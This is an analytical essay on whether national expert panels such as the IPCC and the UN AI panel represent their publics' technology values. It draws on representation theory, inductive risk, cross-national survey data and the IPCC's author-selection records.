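# Do national expert panels represent national publics on technology values?

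## What it means for an expert panel to represent a country

International bodies that assess new technologies recruit members for their expertise and usually also, by rule or custom, for the country or region they come from. A group chosen on both grounds is a *national expert panel*. Examples include the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, and the scientific panel on artificial intelligence that the United Nations set up in 2025. Such a panel gives the world's peoples a say only if its experts share, or at least convey, what their compatriots value, fear and will accept in a technology.

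The United Nations' *Panel Members* page for the AI panel lists Alvitta Ottley under Saint Kitts and Nevis. According to her biography, she is an associate professor at Washington University in St. Louis, Missouri, and works on human-computer interaction and data visualization. The St. Louis American covered her appointment as news about a Washington University professor. Her case is fairly ordinary. Adji Bousso Dieng is listed under Senegal and works at Princeton, and Hoda Heidari is listed under Iran and works at Carnegie Mellon. In ten of the forty biographies, every post mentioned is outside the listed country.

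The listing suggests that Ottley has some tie to Saint Kitts and Nevis, probably nationality or origin, and that the UN wanted a geographical spread. It doesn't show that she lives there, takes instructions from its government, or knows what its people think about chatbots in schools, let alone that she agrees with them. This isn't a criticism of Ottley, since nobody appointed her to do those things. United Nations in India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* announced the same forty names and quoted Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that the members "will serve in their personal capacity", but its headline put one member's nationality first.

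### Three roles of a national seat

A national seat can have three roles, and success in one is not evidence of success in the others.

One way for experts to represent a country is to bring local knowledge. Someone who has studied Caribbean coasts knows things about them that a glaciologist in Oslo does not. When the University of the West Indies, UWI (2025), announced that seven of its scientists would work on the IPCC's next assessment, it quoted its vice-chancellor, Hilary Beckles, on making sure that "the realities of small island nations" shape adaptation policy.

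Another role of national representation is to secure the consent of governments. According to Pearce and Mahony (2023), when the IPCC began, some developing countries were uneasy about its position between science and policy because they feared that Western dominance of climate science would let Western countries dictate terms. Seats for non-Western countries make it harder for their governments to dismiss the result as foreign. This role requires governments to accept the body, whether or not its experts resemble anybody.

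The remaining role is to speak for a public's values. An expert fills it only if they share the public's judgements or report them accurately. A hydrologist who knows Barbados's aquifers well may still hold a view of solar geoengineering that few Barbadians share.

Most panels claim only the knowledge and consent roles, but they are often described more loosely. Craig Ramlal, an engineer in Trinidad, joined an earlier UN advisory body on AI. Riley's profile of him for his university, *Global AI, Local Vision*, described him as pleased to "represent" Latin America and the Caribbean there. UWI used the phrase "Caribbean Voices" in the heading of its own announcement.

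The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises the philosopher Wendy Salkin's account of how this happens. In her account, an audience can make someone an *informal representative* of a group, without election or appointment, by treating that person's statements as the group's own or by relying on that person to find out what the group wants. The person may not know this has happened, or may object to it. Salkin insists that this is not authorization, because the group has granted nothing. So even a sincere disclaimer that Ottley speaks in a personal capacity doesn't stop delegates and journalists from hearing Ottley as speaking for Saint Kitts and Nevis.

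### Resembling people and acting for them

Most modern discussion of representation starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which distinguishes several meanings of the word, two of which matter most here.

*Descriptive representation* is the extent to which a body's members share the traits of the people they represent, such as nationality, sex, class or religion. A bioethics commission with the same proportions of women, Catholics and rural residents as its country would be descriptively representative on those traits, regardless of what it recommended. *Substantive representation* is action on people's behalf. A Swiss epidemiologist who presses for a vaccine that Malawian villages can store without refrigeration, because Malawians want one, represents them substantively on that point despite having little in common with them. Listing a panelist's country shows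 descriptive representation only on nationality. Most people on such lists also have doctorates, unlike most of their compatriots.

Pitkin thought representation depended more on action than on resemblance. To represent people, on her account, is to act in their interest "in a manner responsive to them", and she objected that resemblance leaves no room for accountability. Later theorists have defended resemblance on narrower grounds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Anne Phillips argues that members of excluded groups put overlooked interests on the agenda. Jane Mansbridge argues that descriptive representation is useful in some circumstances, such as when a group distrusts those in charge or when its interests are still "uncrystallized". The second case fits new technology fairly well. If people have not yet formed a view of AI tutors, there is nothing to poll, and someone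 who grew up in their schools may notice a problem that nobody else on the panel would. This is a decent argument for national seats, but people who share one trait can still differ in many other ways. Iris Marion Young gives the example of a Latino representative who unintentionally speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay ones.

Mansbridge also explains why the experts' own values matter so much. Voters can keep a legislator in line by threatening to remove her. They can also rely on selection, which means finding someone who already wants what they want and then leaving her alone. Citizens of Saint Kitts and Nevis can't remove anyone from the UN panel. That leaves selection, which works only if the person chosen already has similar aims. Whether experts' aims are similar to their publics' is an empirical question.

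Edmund Burke told his electors in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgement and would betray them by giving it up for their opinion. On this *trustee* view, a panel member should do what is good for people, so disagreeing with them does not show a failure to represent them. This is an old objection to judging panels by whether they share the public's opinions. The view seems right for matters of fact. A toxicologist who knows that a food additive is harmless, for example, does not help a frightened public by pretending otherwise. It is much less convincing for matters of value, because the trustee would need to know what is good for people apart from what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the literature has no agreed measure of such objective interests, and that political scientists have largely studied expressed preferences instead.

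Brown (2008) makes a more modest proposal in *Fairly Balanced*, a study of the law that requires US federal advisory committees to balance their members' points of view. Brown found that officials judged members classed as "experts" by professional competence and members classed as "representatives" by political interests, as if the experts had no politics. He proposes that both kinds of member bring *perspectives*, meaning the questions and concerns that come from shared social experience or training. A national seat could plausibly supply such a perspective, but a perspective is a starting point for discussion, and two people who share one can end up wanting different things.

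### Why expert advice contains value judgements

These questions matter only if experts do more than report facts, since a Kenyan and a Norwegian chemist should get the same boiling point. Some panels clearly do more, such as those that recommend for or against editing human embryos. It is harder to show that values also enter advice that looks purely factual, such as "this chemical is safe". The standard argument that they do is based on *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

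Richard Rudner gave the classic version of this argument in 1953. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

A little arithmetic makes this concrete. Suppose a panel must call a solvent safe or dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that it causes cancer at the permitted dose. Let *H* be the loss if the panel calls it safe and is wrong (illness), and *R* the loss if the panel calls it dangerous and is wrong (needless regulation). The expected loss from "safe" is *pH*, and from "dangerous" it is (1 − *p*)*R*. So "safe" is the better verdict only when

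*p* < *R* / (*R* + *H*).

A panellist who thinks the illness is nine times as bad as the needless regulation will accept "safe" when *p* is below 10 percent. One who thinks it is ninety-nine times as bad will accept it only below 1 percent. If both have read the same studies and put *p* at 5 percent, only the first will sign the statement. The same calculation applies to a panel that must say whether an AI model is safe to release.

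Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found the problem in toxicology. In 1978 researchers at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats dosed with dioxin, an industrial pollutant, which regulators relied on heavily. Pathologists classified the same liver slides from the female rats three times, for the original paper, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990, and the tumour counts differed. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree even with a newer classification scheme, so they voted, and four out of seven counted as a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that reading. A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who calls them all malignant. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not fully solve this, because the higher doses visibly damaged the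 liver.

A similar choice came up over whether dioxin has a threshold, a dose below which it causes no cancer. With fifty rats at each dose, the study could not have detected a rise of one percentage point in cancers, so seeing no effect at the lowest dose did little to settle the question. Countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than those that did not, such as the United States. The case shows that the evidence left enough room for values to matter for policy. Douglas does not show that anyone's values caused a particular reading of the slides, since training or the new scheme could explain some of the difference between readings.

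The opposing view, known as the *value-free ideal*, is that social and moral values have no place in judging evidence. Jeffrey (1956) answered Rudner by denying that scientists accept or reject hypotheses at all. He argued that they should state probabilities and let others decide what to do. In the solvent case, the panel would report only "5 percent." In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argued that science has good internal reasons for its standards of evidence. They also argued that social values would make matters worse, because people disagree about those values with no agreed way to settle it, and because scientists would be tempted into wishful thinking.

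Panels that follow Jeffrey's advice and publish probabilities leave more of the decision to others, but not all of it. By the time a panel reports "5 percent", someone has already classified the slides and picked the dose model, and as Douglas points out, the officials who receive the number never see those choices. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, add that no formal method removes the trade-offs. Uygun Tunç and Tunç raise a serious worry about wishful thinking in science generally, but they also treat a narrower version of Rudner's argument, limited to claims with foreseeable practical effects, as a problem mainly for policy advice, which is what these panels produce. Douglas goes further and calls value-free science "unacceptable science" for that kind of work. Even without accepting her view, one can grant that a panel's values can affect its findings,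 but the philosophical argument can't show how often they do or by how much.

### Values and forecasts

*Technology values* are judgements about which benefits, risks and moral limits of a technology matter, and how much. They differ from forecasts, which are beliefs about what the technology will do. In the solvent example, *p* is a forecast, while the ratio of *H* to *R* expresses a value. A *value gap* is a difference between how a country's experts and its public answer the same value question.

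Many published "expert-public gaps" partly or wholly reflect different beliefs about facts rather than different values in this sense. For example, when a survey asks whether AI will do more good than harm over the next twenty years, an AI researcher might say yes and a nurse no. The nurse may expect more job losses, or may expect the same losses but mind them more. We can't tell which from their answers alone. A better value question fixes the facts, for instance by asking whether a hospital may use a program that diagnoses cancer as accurately as a doctor but whose decisions nobody can explain.

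If experts and the public disagree because their forecasts differ, better information might close the gap, and the public loses nothing when experts with better forecasts advise on its behalf. Experts have no such advantage when the disagreement is about values.

Survey researchers have made partial attempts to separate values from forecasts. Nisbet and Nisbet's *The Public Face of Science Across the World* analysed answers from 81,000 people in 54 countries, collected between 2010 and 2014. It measured optimism about what science will do for society separately from reservations about its effect on traditional values and about the speed of change. People in richer countries tended to be less optimistic and to have more reservations. Among the least educated, those in the richest countries had far more reservations than those in poorer ones, which Nisbet and Nisbet suggest may reflect a justified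 fear of losing jobs or of being unable to afford the benefits. That fear is partly a forecast, so the reservations measure isn't a clean measure of values. The study also covers only publics, not experts.

Because of inductive risk, experts' factual judgements can also depend on their values. An expert who answers "safe" to a yes-or-no question has applied a threshold for safety, so the answer contains a value judgement even though it sounds like a forecast. Asking for a probability instead avoids some of this problem.

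### Three grades of evidence

Researchers have rarely asked both sitting panel members and their publics about their values, so most of the evidence is indirect. It falls into three grades.

The most useful evidence compares the survey answers, votes or commission recommendations of *actual members* with public opinion in the same country. Such studies tend to be small, and a commission's published opinion may not show disagreements among its members.

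Evidence about *the expert pool* comes from surveys of the people from whom panels recruit, such as AI researchers or toxicologists. Applying it to a panel assumes that the selectors picked people whose values are typical of the pool, and they may not have. A panel chosen to include ethicists and child-rights specialists alongside engineers could be closer to the public in its values than the profession is, while one chosen for industry experience could be further away.

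Evidence about *elites in general*, such as officials, legislators or university graduates, is the most plentiful but also the weakest, because using it means also assuming that experts in a technology think like other educated and well-placed people. Experts may think differently because they know the technology's dangers better or have staked their careers on it.

National labels complicate the last two grades because surveys usually recruit people by where they live. For example, a survey of computer scientists working in Saint Kitts and Nevis would not include Ottley.

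## How much of a public's values a few experts could carry

Suppose selectors wanted one panelist to represent the values of Saint Kitts and Nevis and could choose anyone in the country, expert or not. That person would have only one opinion on each question, even where citizens disagree. If 60 percent of citizens would let a chatbot teach their children and 40 percent would not, the panelist would disagree with at least 40 percent of citizens.

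A panel can therefore misrepresent publics because it is small, or because its members differ from their compatriots in a consistent direction. Adding members would reduce the first problem but not the second. Simple arithmetic shows how much each could matter.

### Three measures of a value gap

The simplest measure is the *difference in averages*, which is the experts' average answer minus the public's, on a scale from 0 (never acceptable) to 1 (always acceptable).

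The *overlap* between two groups is the smaller of their shares for each possible answer, added up across all answers. It ranges from 0 percent, when the groups have no answer in common, to 100 percent, when their distributions are identical.

*Majority agreement* is just whether most experts and most citizens come down on the same side.

On a yes-or-no question, the difference in averages and the overlap contain the same information. If 55 percent of citizens and 95 percent of experts say yes, the averages differ by 40 points and the distributions overlap by 60 percent. The size of the gap does not determine whether the majorities agree. In this example, both majorities say yes despite the 40-point gap. If 48 percent of citizens and 52 percent of experts said yes, the majorities would disagree even though the gap was only 4 points.

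When a question has more than two possible answers, two groups can have the same average without sharing any answers. Suppose a hospital wants to use a diagnostic program that nobody can explain, and people can strongly oppose this (0), mildly oppose it (1/3), mildly support it (2/3) or strongly support it (1). Among citizens, 55 percent mildly oppose it and 45 percent strongly support it. Among experts, 95 percent mildly support it and 5 percent strongly oppose it. Both averages are 0.63, but no expert gives the same answer as any citizen, and the citizens would vote against the program while the experts would vote for it.

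Which measure matters depends on the panel's job. Majority agreement is the natural test for a panel that votes on embryo editing. For a panel that decides how safe a chemical has to be, the average matters more, because a modest shift in how much weight members give to illness changes the threshold. Overlap matters for whether citizens with an unusual view have anyone on the panel who shares it. If one citizen in five holds a view and seats go to citizens at random, the chance that no member holds it is 80 percent with one seat, 51 percent with three, and 11 percent with ten.

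### The error of a panel's average

Averages are the easiest of the three to calculate with. For a panel with *k* experts from each of *N* countries, the question is how well the panel's average opinion estimates the average of the *N* national publics, with every country counting equally.

Write *m* for the public's average in one of the countries. An expert's opinion *x* is then a sum of four parts:

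*x* = *m* + *B* + *g* + *e*.

*B* is the *shared gap*, the part of the value gap that is the same in every country. *g* is this country's gap minus *B*. It averages zero across countries, with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of *t*. *e* is the expert's departure from the other experts in the country, which averages zero with a standard deviation of *s*.

Average *x* over the whole panel and subtract the average of the publics. The *m*'s cancel, and what remains is *B*, plus the average of *N* country departures, plus the average of *Nk* personal ones. Averaging *n* independent quantities divides their variance (the square of the standard deviation) by *n*, and independent departures contribute no cross terms when squared. So

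expected squared error = *B*² + *t*²/*N* + *s*²/(*Nk*).

The square root of this gives a typical error on the original scale.

For an invented example, let *B* = 0.20, *t* = 0.15 and *s* = 0.45, which is close to the maximum of 0.5 that occurs when half the people answer 0 and half answer 1. Suppose also that citizens vary as much as experts do. A randomly drawn citizen does not differ systematically from the public, so only the last term applies.

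| Who is on the panel | *B*² | *t*²/*N* | *s*²/(*Nk*) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert from one country | 0.0400 | 0.0225 | 0.2025 | 0.515 |
| One random citizen | 0 | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.450 |
| Forty experts, one per country | 0.0400 | 0.0006 | 0.0051 | 0.214 |
| Forty random citizens, one per country | 0 | 0 | 0.0051 | 0.071 |
| Eighty experts, two per country | 0.0400 | 0.0006 | 0.0025 | 0.208 |

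With a single seat, most of the error is noise. An expert errs by about 0.51 and a randomly chosen citizen by 0.45, so replacing experts with ordinary people would hardly help. With forty seats, the experts' average is three times as far off as the citizens', and almost all of its error comes from the shared gap, *B*. This gap becomes the larger part of the error once the panel has six countries. Doubling the panel from forty to eighty experts reduces the error by less than 0.01, and an infinitely large panel would still err by 0.20.

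Adding countries reduces noise but not a shared gap, so a panel could become steadily more international without getting closer to the world's publics. This conclusion depends on the invented value of *B*, though. If *B* were 0.05, forty experts would err by only 0.09, and going to eighty countries would reduce that to 0.07, which may be a worthwhile improvement. To find the true value, researchers need paired surveys, which put the same questions to experts and to a public sample.

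The formula also relies on assumptions that real panels break, such as that experts are independent draws. Experts who trained in the same few departments may share opinions that other experts in their countries don't hold. If the personal departures of any two panelists had a correlation of just 0.1, the error of the forty-expert panel would rise from 0.21 to about 0.26, and adding more experts could not bring it below 0.25.

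Weighting countries equally is also a choice, and it makes Saint Kitts and Nevis count as much as India. Counting every person equally would mean weighting both the publics and the experts by population. If two of the forty countries each have a fifth of the people and the rest share the remainder evenly, two experts then get two fifths of the panel's weight, and the panel's error rises to about 0.25.

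Finally, panels argue, draft and sometimes vote rather than average their members' opinions, so a consensus text may end up close to the views of the most stubborn member. The formula is best read as a rough guide to what the membership makes possible.

### Opinion about AI in 24 countries

The personal spread *s* is the largest number in the example, and real publics seem to divide about that much. The long-running World Values Survey puts a common questionnaire to people in many countries. Its latest round, Wave 8, includes a question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional data from 40,960 people in 24 national samples, including Bangladesh, Bolivia, Kenya, Japan and Sweden.

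Among respondents who picked a side, 57.4 percent were favourable. A two-way question with that split has a standard deviation of √(0.574 × 0.426), or about 0.49, so one random respondent would be a slightly worse guide to the average than the citizen in the example. Another 11.8 percent of the full sample had never heard of AI, which can't be true of any AI expert.

The question mixes values with forecasts, but it is one on which a government might hope that its national expert speaks for the country.

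Flanders and Nungsari wanted to know whether people with different wider values also hold different views on AI. They used an algorithm to group people with similar answers across 243 survey variables, on topics such as religion, family, trust and social position, into eleven profiles. The variables excluded the AI question and anything that identified a respondent's country. The researchers then looked at the views on AI in each profile.

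The least favourable profile, labelled "religious social traditionalists", was 49.1 percent favourable, and the most favourable, "secular private-choice individualists", was 62.2 percent. The ranking does not simply follow religiosity, because three other profiles with strong religious leanings were between 60 and 61 percent favourable, above several secular ones.

Large numbers of people in every profile took each side. Differences between the profile averages accounted for only 0.70 percent of the variance in individual answers, and the rest lay within profiles. The share is this small despite the 13-point range in averages because variance is based on squared distances. A typical profile average is about 4 points from the overall average, while a typical individual answer is about 49 points from it. So a selection committee could find someone whose views on God, family and government are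 typical of her country and still know very little about whether she agrees with her compatriots about AI.

Many respondents changed groups when Flanders and Nungsari rebuilt the profiles from equal numbers of people per country, so the profiles are not stable. The rebuilt profiles were still only weakly related to people's views. Favourable views ranged from 50.5 to 67.6 percent, and profile averages accounted for about 1 percent of the variance or a little less.

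Each profile includes people from different countries, so none of this measures how much countries differ. Flanders and Nungsari compare three groups of countries with similar values. Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco were 65.7 percent favourable on average. A group of ten that includes Canada, Greece, Japan and the United States averaged 61.0 percent, and a more mixed group of ten, including Colombia, Nigeria and Pakistan, averaged 57.3 percent. Countries also differ within each group, so these averages understate national differences.

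A test of prediction provides a better argument for national seats. Flanders and Nungsari trained statistical models to distinguish respondents favourable to AI from unfavourable ones by their other answers. They scored each model by how often it ranked a random favourable respondent above a random unfavourable one, so guessing would score 0.50. Models trained and tested within one country averaged 0.73. Models trained on 23 countries and tested on the one left out averaged 0.65, and they scored below 0.55 for Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco. The answers that go with enthusiasm for AI elsewhere barely help predict who is enthusiastic in Egypt. Someone who knows Egypt might do better, but the study didn't test people's predictions.

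The study also suggests that a general belief that science and technology make the world better could be a source of a shared gap. This belief was the best predictor of a favourable view of AI, and it was among the ten strongest predictors in at least one model run for all 24 countries. People who spend their careers on a technology presumably hold it more strongly than most of their compatriots do. If so, they would lean towards AI in much the same way in Canada as in Peru, and that lean would be part of *B*, which averaging can't remove. In the group with Bangladesh and Egypt, however, the link was slightly negative and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The survey also covered only publics, so it doesn't show whether experts actually lean this way.

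### Wider values within and between countries

A much larger dataset gives direct estimates of how much of the variation in political attitudes lies within countries rather than between them. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, combined twelve international survey programmes with election studies from 17 countries. They placed 2.13 million people in 155 countries on five common scales, using questions that appeared in more than one programme to link the rest. After removing measurement error and differences between survey programmes, they found that 91 percent of the variance in economic attitudes lay within countries, compared with 78 percent for distrust of elites, 70 percent for commitment to democracy, 62 percent for social liberalism and 58 percent for views on religion in government.

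None of these scales measures views on technology, but opinions on embryo editing or AI companions plausibly depend on social liberalism and religion, the scales on which countries differ most. A national seat may therefore matter more for those topics than for whether the state should pay for AI-related job retraining.

A country's average was also a poor predictor of how divided its people were. Across the five scales, the correlation between average and spread ranged from −0.23 to +0.24. Two countries with the same average could need quite different numbers of panelists to cover their opinions.

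People's views on one issue also don't reliably predict their views on another. In the median country, Ibrahim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.01 between a person's social and economic positions. The United States is an outlier at 0.54, which may be why Americans in particular expect to be able to infer a person's other opinions from one. An expert who matches her public on one question may therefore not match it on the next. If 60 percent of a country takes the majority side on each of five unrelated questions, only about 8 percent (0.6⁵) takes the majority side on all five.

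Ibrahim and colleagues also compared people with more and less education, which is evidence about elites in general rather than about experts. The highly educated were more hostile to elites than people with only primary schooling in 36 of 39 countries in Sub-Saharan Africa, and less hostile in 33 of 44 in Europe and Central Asia. In a panel of graduates from both regions, these opposite gaps would partly cancel. In the formula, gaps that vary in direction like this raise *t* rather than *B*. A difference between educated people and their compatriots therefore threatens a large international panel only if it has the same direction across countries.

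### Why published shares differ

Estimates for basic values, such as how much people prize tradition or independence, mostly agree in direction but vary a good deal. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three instruments, covering students and teachers in 67 countries and representative samples in 19 European countries and in 62 countries worldwide. With all three, they found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Conformity was the only value that looked like a good marker of national culture. Consensus across countries is a slightly different finding from wide variation within them. If most people everywhere rank autonomy near the top, an expert from any country is a passable guide to how the public ranks it.

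Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies based on the framework of Geert Hofstede, who ranked countries on work-related values in 1980. They found that about 80 percent of the variation lay within countries. Earlier estimates they cite put the share between countries at 10 to 30 percent in one analysis and 1 to 7 percent in a re-analysis of Hofstede's own data.

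Some of this disagreement comes from what the researchers ask about. For *Cross-cultural differences in a global "survey of world views"* (2015), Saucier, Kenner and colleagues put 281 items to people in 30 countries, nearly all of them college students. Country accounted for an average of 12 percent of the variance across all items, but 8 percent on a short measure of basic values and 34 percent on religious belief and practice. Scoring also matters. The religion figure fell to 26 percent when Saucier and colleagues adjusted for differences in how freely people use the ends of a scale. The student sample is a weak basis for describing whole publics, but it is somewhat relevant to expert panels because almost all panelists were once students. These results suggest that national differences in religion can survive a university education.

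A more basic objection is that shares of individual variance are the wrong measure. In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue that culture is collective by definition, so much of the variation between individuals is noise that should be averaged away. When they averaged World Values Survey responses within towns and regions, nations accounted for most of the remaining variation, and ethnic, linguistic and religious groups added very little.

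Both camps can be right. Suppose 10 percent of the variance in some value lies between countries and 90 percent between individuals, with no differences between towns in the same country. Averaging the answers of 50 people in each town shrinks the individual part from 90 to 1.8. Countries then account for 10 parts out of 11.8, or 85 percent, of the variance between town averages, even though the individual answers are unchanged.

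The individual figure is usually the relevant one for a panel seat, because the seat goes to a person rather than a town's average. But the national average that Akaliyski and colleagues describe is real, and an expert can know and report it without sharing those values. National seats are easier to defend on the grounds that experts can report their country's values than on the assumption that a Moroccan panelist, for example, will hold typical Moroccan values.

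Even when only a small share of the variance lies between countries, they can differ in ways that matter politically. If 45 percent of people in one country and 75 percent in another of equal size approve of a technology, about 91 percent of the variance lies within the two countries, even though their majorities take opposite sides.

Nationality is also a fairly good guide to values compared with other traits that selectors might use. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), a study of how well language models imitate national opinion, also examines human answers to the World Values Survey. It compares pairs of groups that differ in a single trait, such as two groups of the same sex, age, education and income from different countries. Changing the country generally shifted the answers more than changing any of the other four traits. Pairs that differed in country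 were further apart than pairs that differed in education in roughly 82 percent of comparisons, and further apart than pairs that differed in sex in about 92 percent. A selector who could use only these five traits would do best to pick by country.

Profession was not among the five. Taras and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions and social classes than of countries. They studied work values, where occupation might be expected to matter most, so their suggestion may not apply to technology values. If it does, a panel of forty computer scientists would vary by country but share a profession, and any values common to that profession would contribute directly to *B*.

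## How the IPCC and the WHO choose experts, and who is chosen

A panel's mix of countries and professions depends on who nominates candidates and who chooses among them. The IPCC and the World Health Organization (WHO) publish their selection rules and the names of many of the people they select. These records cover the nationality, sex, employer and field of actual panel members, but not their opinions.

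The "panel" in the IPCC's name consists of 195 governments. For each assessment, the governments elect a Bureau of scientists, and the Bureau appoints several hundred unpaid authors to review the published research. These authors are the national expert panel in this case. Their three Working Groups cover the physical science of climate change (I), its impacts and adaptation to them (II), and ways to limit it (III).

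### How a scientist becomes an IPCC author

Under its published procedures (2018), the IPCC begins by calling for nominations. The call for the seventh assessment, which is due to finish in late 2029, closed on 17 April 2025. Candidates send a form and a CV in English to their country's *national focal point*, a government office that handles IPCC business. Britain's is in the energy ministry, according to the UK government's *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report AR7 details and how to apply* (2025). Candidates can also apply through an *observer organisation*, such as a university or UN body that member governments have admitted to IPCC meetings.

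The call excludes people who never hear of it, and many others can't spare the time. In an IPCC survey of its contributors, 55 percent named lack of time as a barrier to taking part (cited in Tandon, 2023, *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief). In 2025, the working groups ran almost twenty webinars for different regions and for Indigenous peoples to attract a wider range of candidates.

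Some focal points then forward every CV they receive, while others make their own selection first. Adam Standring, a sociologist who has interviewed dozens of IPCC authors, told Tandon that in some countries the process is essentially political and "you have to be 'friendly' to the government". One African author never heard back from the focal point and had to apply through an observer organisation. Any screening for political opinions probably happens at this stage, but it would test whether candidates agree with the government rather than with the public.

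The Bureau makes the selection. In IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025), the group's co-chairs describe how they reduced 1,019 nominees to 193 authors in about ten weeks:

1. Support staff compiled the nominations and sorted the candidates' expertise by keywords that the group's Bureau members had agreed.
2. Bureau members picked 15 people for each chapter from the full list, and then about nine from the resulting long list.
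3. The co-chairs proposed a team for each chapter, and the Bureau members agreed on the coordinating lead authors, who run the chapters.
4. The co-chairs revised the remaining names after comments by email, and the Bureau members settled the teams at a two-day meeting in Geneva.

Working Group III did much the same with 1,211 nominees. The IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2025) adds that the group's Bureau members ranked the nominees independently before discussing them, which should limit the influence of whoever speaks first.

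These stages favour people with strong publication records and, possibly, good connections. Izidine Pinto, an author from Mozambique, told Tandon that the Bureau considers publications, which puts African scientists at a disadvantage. Yamina Saheb, an energy analyst who worked on the sixth assessment, said that Bureau members had written papers with some of the people they chose.

Under IPCC rules, the Bureau must also aim for author teams that reflect the range of "scientific, technical and socio-economic views and expertise", come from different regions, mix newcomers with experienced authors, and are balanced by gender. Each team should include at least one expert from a developing country, and normally two or more. There are no quotas by nationality or sex. Ko Barrett, then an IPCC vice-chair, told Tandon that expertise had to come first.

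The IPCC (2021) explains the "range of views" as the range "held in the scientific community", which doesn't require including people with different values. The rules don't mention nominees' views on how to divide emission cuts fairly, or how many of their compatriots share those views. The word "socio-economic" comes closest to requiring a range of values, because economists disagree about how much weight to give the welfare of future generations, which is partly a moral question. A Bureau that wants a range of economists will therefore probably get some range of values, though only the range found among economists.

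The balancing rules seem to have affected who was selected. The table, calculated from figures the IPCC reported, shows how nominees for Working Group I fared.

| Nominees for Working Group I | Nominated | Selected | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,019 | 193 | 19% |
| Women | 321 | 83 | 26% |
| Men | 698 | 110 | 16% |
| Developing and transition countries | 485 | 88 | 18% |
| Developed countries | 534 | 105 | 20% |
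| South America | 61 | 19 | 31% |
| Africa | 95 | 22 | 23% |
| Europe | 367 | 65 | 18% |
| Asia | 308 | 41 | 13% |
| Earlier IPCC authors | 174 | 75 | 43% |
| Newcomers | 845 | 118 | 14% |

Women did better in the selection than men, and South Americans and Africans did better than Europeans. Asians did worst. They filled 21 percent of the places, although Asia has about three fifths of the world's people.

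The biggest difference was between earlier authors, who were selected more often, and newcomers. The Bureau may prefer people it knows, or earlier authors may simply be better qualified, and the numbers are consistent with both. The pattern did not hold in Working Group III, where 20 percent of newcomers were selected, compared with 17 percent of the rest.

### Who the authors have been since 1990

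| Assessment | Authors | Women | At institutions in the global south |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1990) | about 100 | 8% | 11% |
| Sixth (2021–2023) | 721 | 33% | 38% |
| Seventh (appointed 2025) | 664 | 46% | 42% |

These figures come from the IPCC and two Carbon Brief analyses, the 2023 one and *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025). Carbon Brief's global south covers Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia except Japan, and Oceania except Australia and New Zealand. The first assessment drew its authors from about 20 countries, and almost 30 percent of them came from the United States. By the sixth assessment, the US share had fallen to around 10 percent. The first assessment's volume on physical science had no women among its authors.

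For the seventh assessment, Tandon counted 59 authors working in Britain, 55 in the United States, 34 in Australia, 32 in Germany and 29 in China. Europe had more than 200 and Africa around 70. Working Group II had the highest share of women, at almost 52 percent.

The IPCC says that its 664 authors come from 111 countries and that 51 percent are from developing countries and economies in transition. Tandon, writing for Carbon Brief, counts 90 countries and puts 42 percent of authors in the global south. Most of the difference is probably because Carbon Brief classifies authors by where they work. When it classified them by citizenship, it found an even split between north and south.

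Progress has been slower for the poorest countries. In *Participant Diversity*, a chapter on IPCC authorship, Standring reports that countries the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income supplied only 14 percent of authors in the sixth assessment. About half of the world's people live in those countries. A panel can therefore have nearly equal numbers of members from "developed" and "developing" countries largely by recruiting in places like China, Brazil and South Africa.

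A few institutions also supply many of the authors. Tandon counted 44 authors from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), 39 from Australia's national science agency and 37 from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany in reports from 1990 to 2023. Only one of the 19 best-represented institutions, the University of Cape Town, was in Africa. In the seventh assessment, 19 institutions have at least five authors each, and together they account for about a fifth of the places. They include the University of the West Indies, with seven authors, and a Saudi petroleum research centre, with five.

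IPCC authors also have similar jobs. In a working paper, *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) looked at 237 experts who worked on the sixth assessment's mitigation report. About 80 percent worked at universities or research institutes, 5 percent in national ministries and 6 percent in the private sector, at companies such as Saudi Aramco and Toyota. These experts assess what governments could do about diets, cars and heating, but hardly any of them can have the outlook of a farmer or a bus driver, whichever countries they come from.

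### Authors with more than one country

The IPCC lists each author's country of citizenship and country of work. These often differ, so the number of authors a country has depends on which is counted. Tandon found that 28 of the 59 authors working in Britain were citizens of other countries, including Kenya, Chile and Spain. Nine of the 29 Indian citizens worked outside India. Only five of the 13 authors at Saudi institutions were Saudi citizens.

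Saheb's case shows why a candidate may be nominated by one country rather than another. She was born in Algeria, has French and Algerian citizenship, and lives and works in Paris. She told Tandon that she first applied through the French focal point, which warned her that the competition would be extremely tough. On its advice, she arranged for Algeria to nominate her instead, with French support, and she became a lead author. She may well know Algeria better than most of her fellow authors. But she sought Algeria's nomination to improve her chances of selection, so it isn't evidence of whether she thinks as Algerians do about energy.

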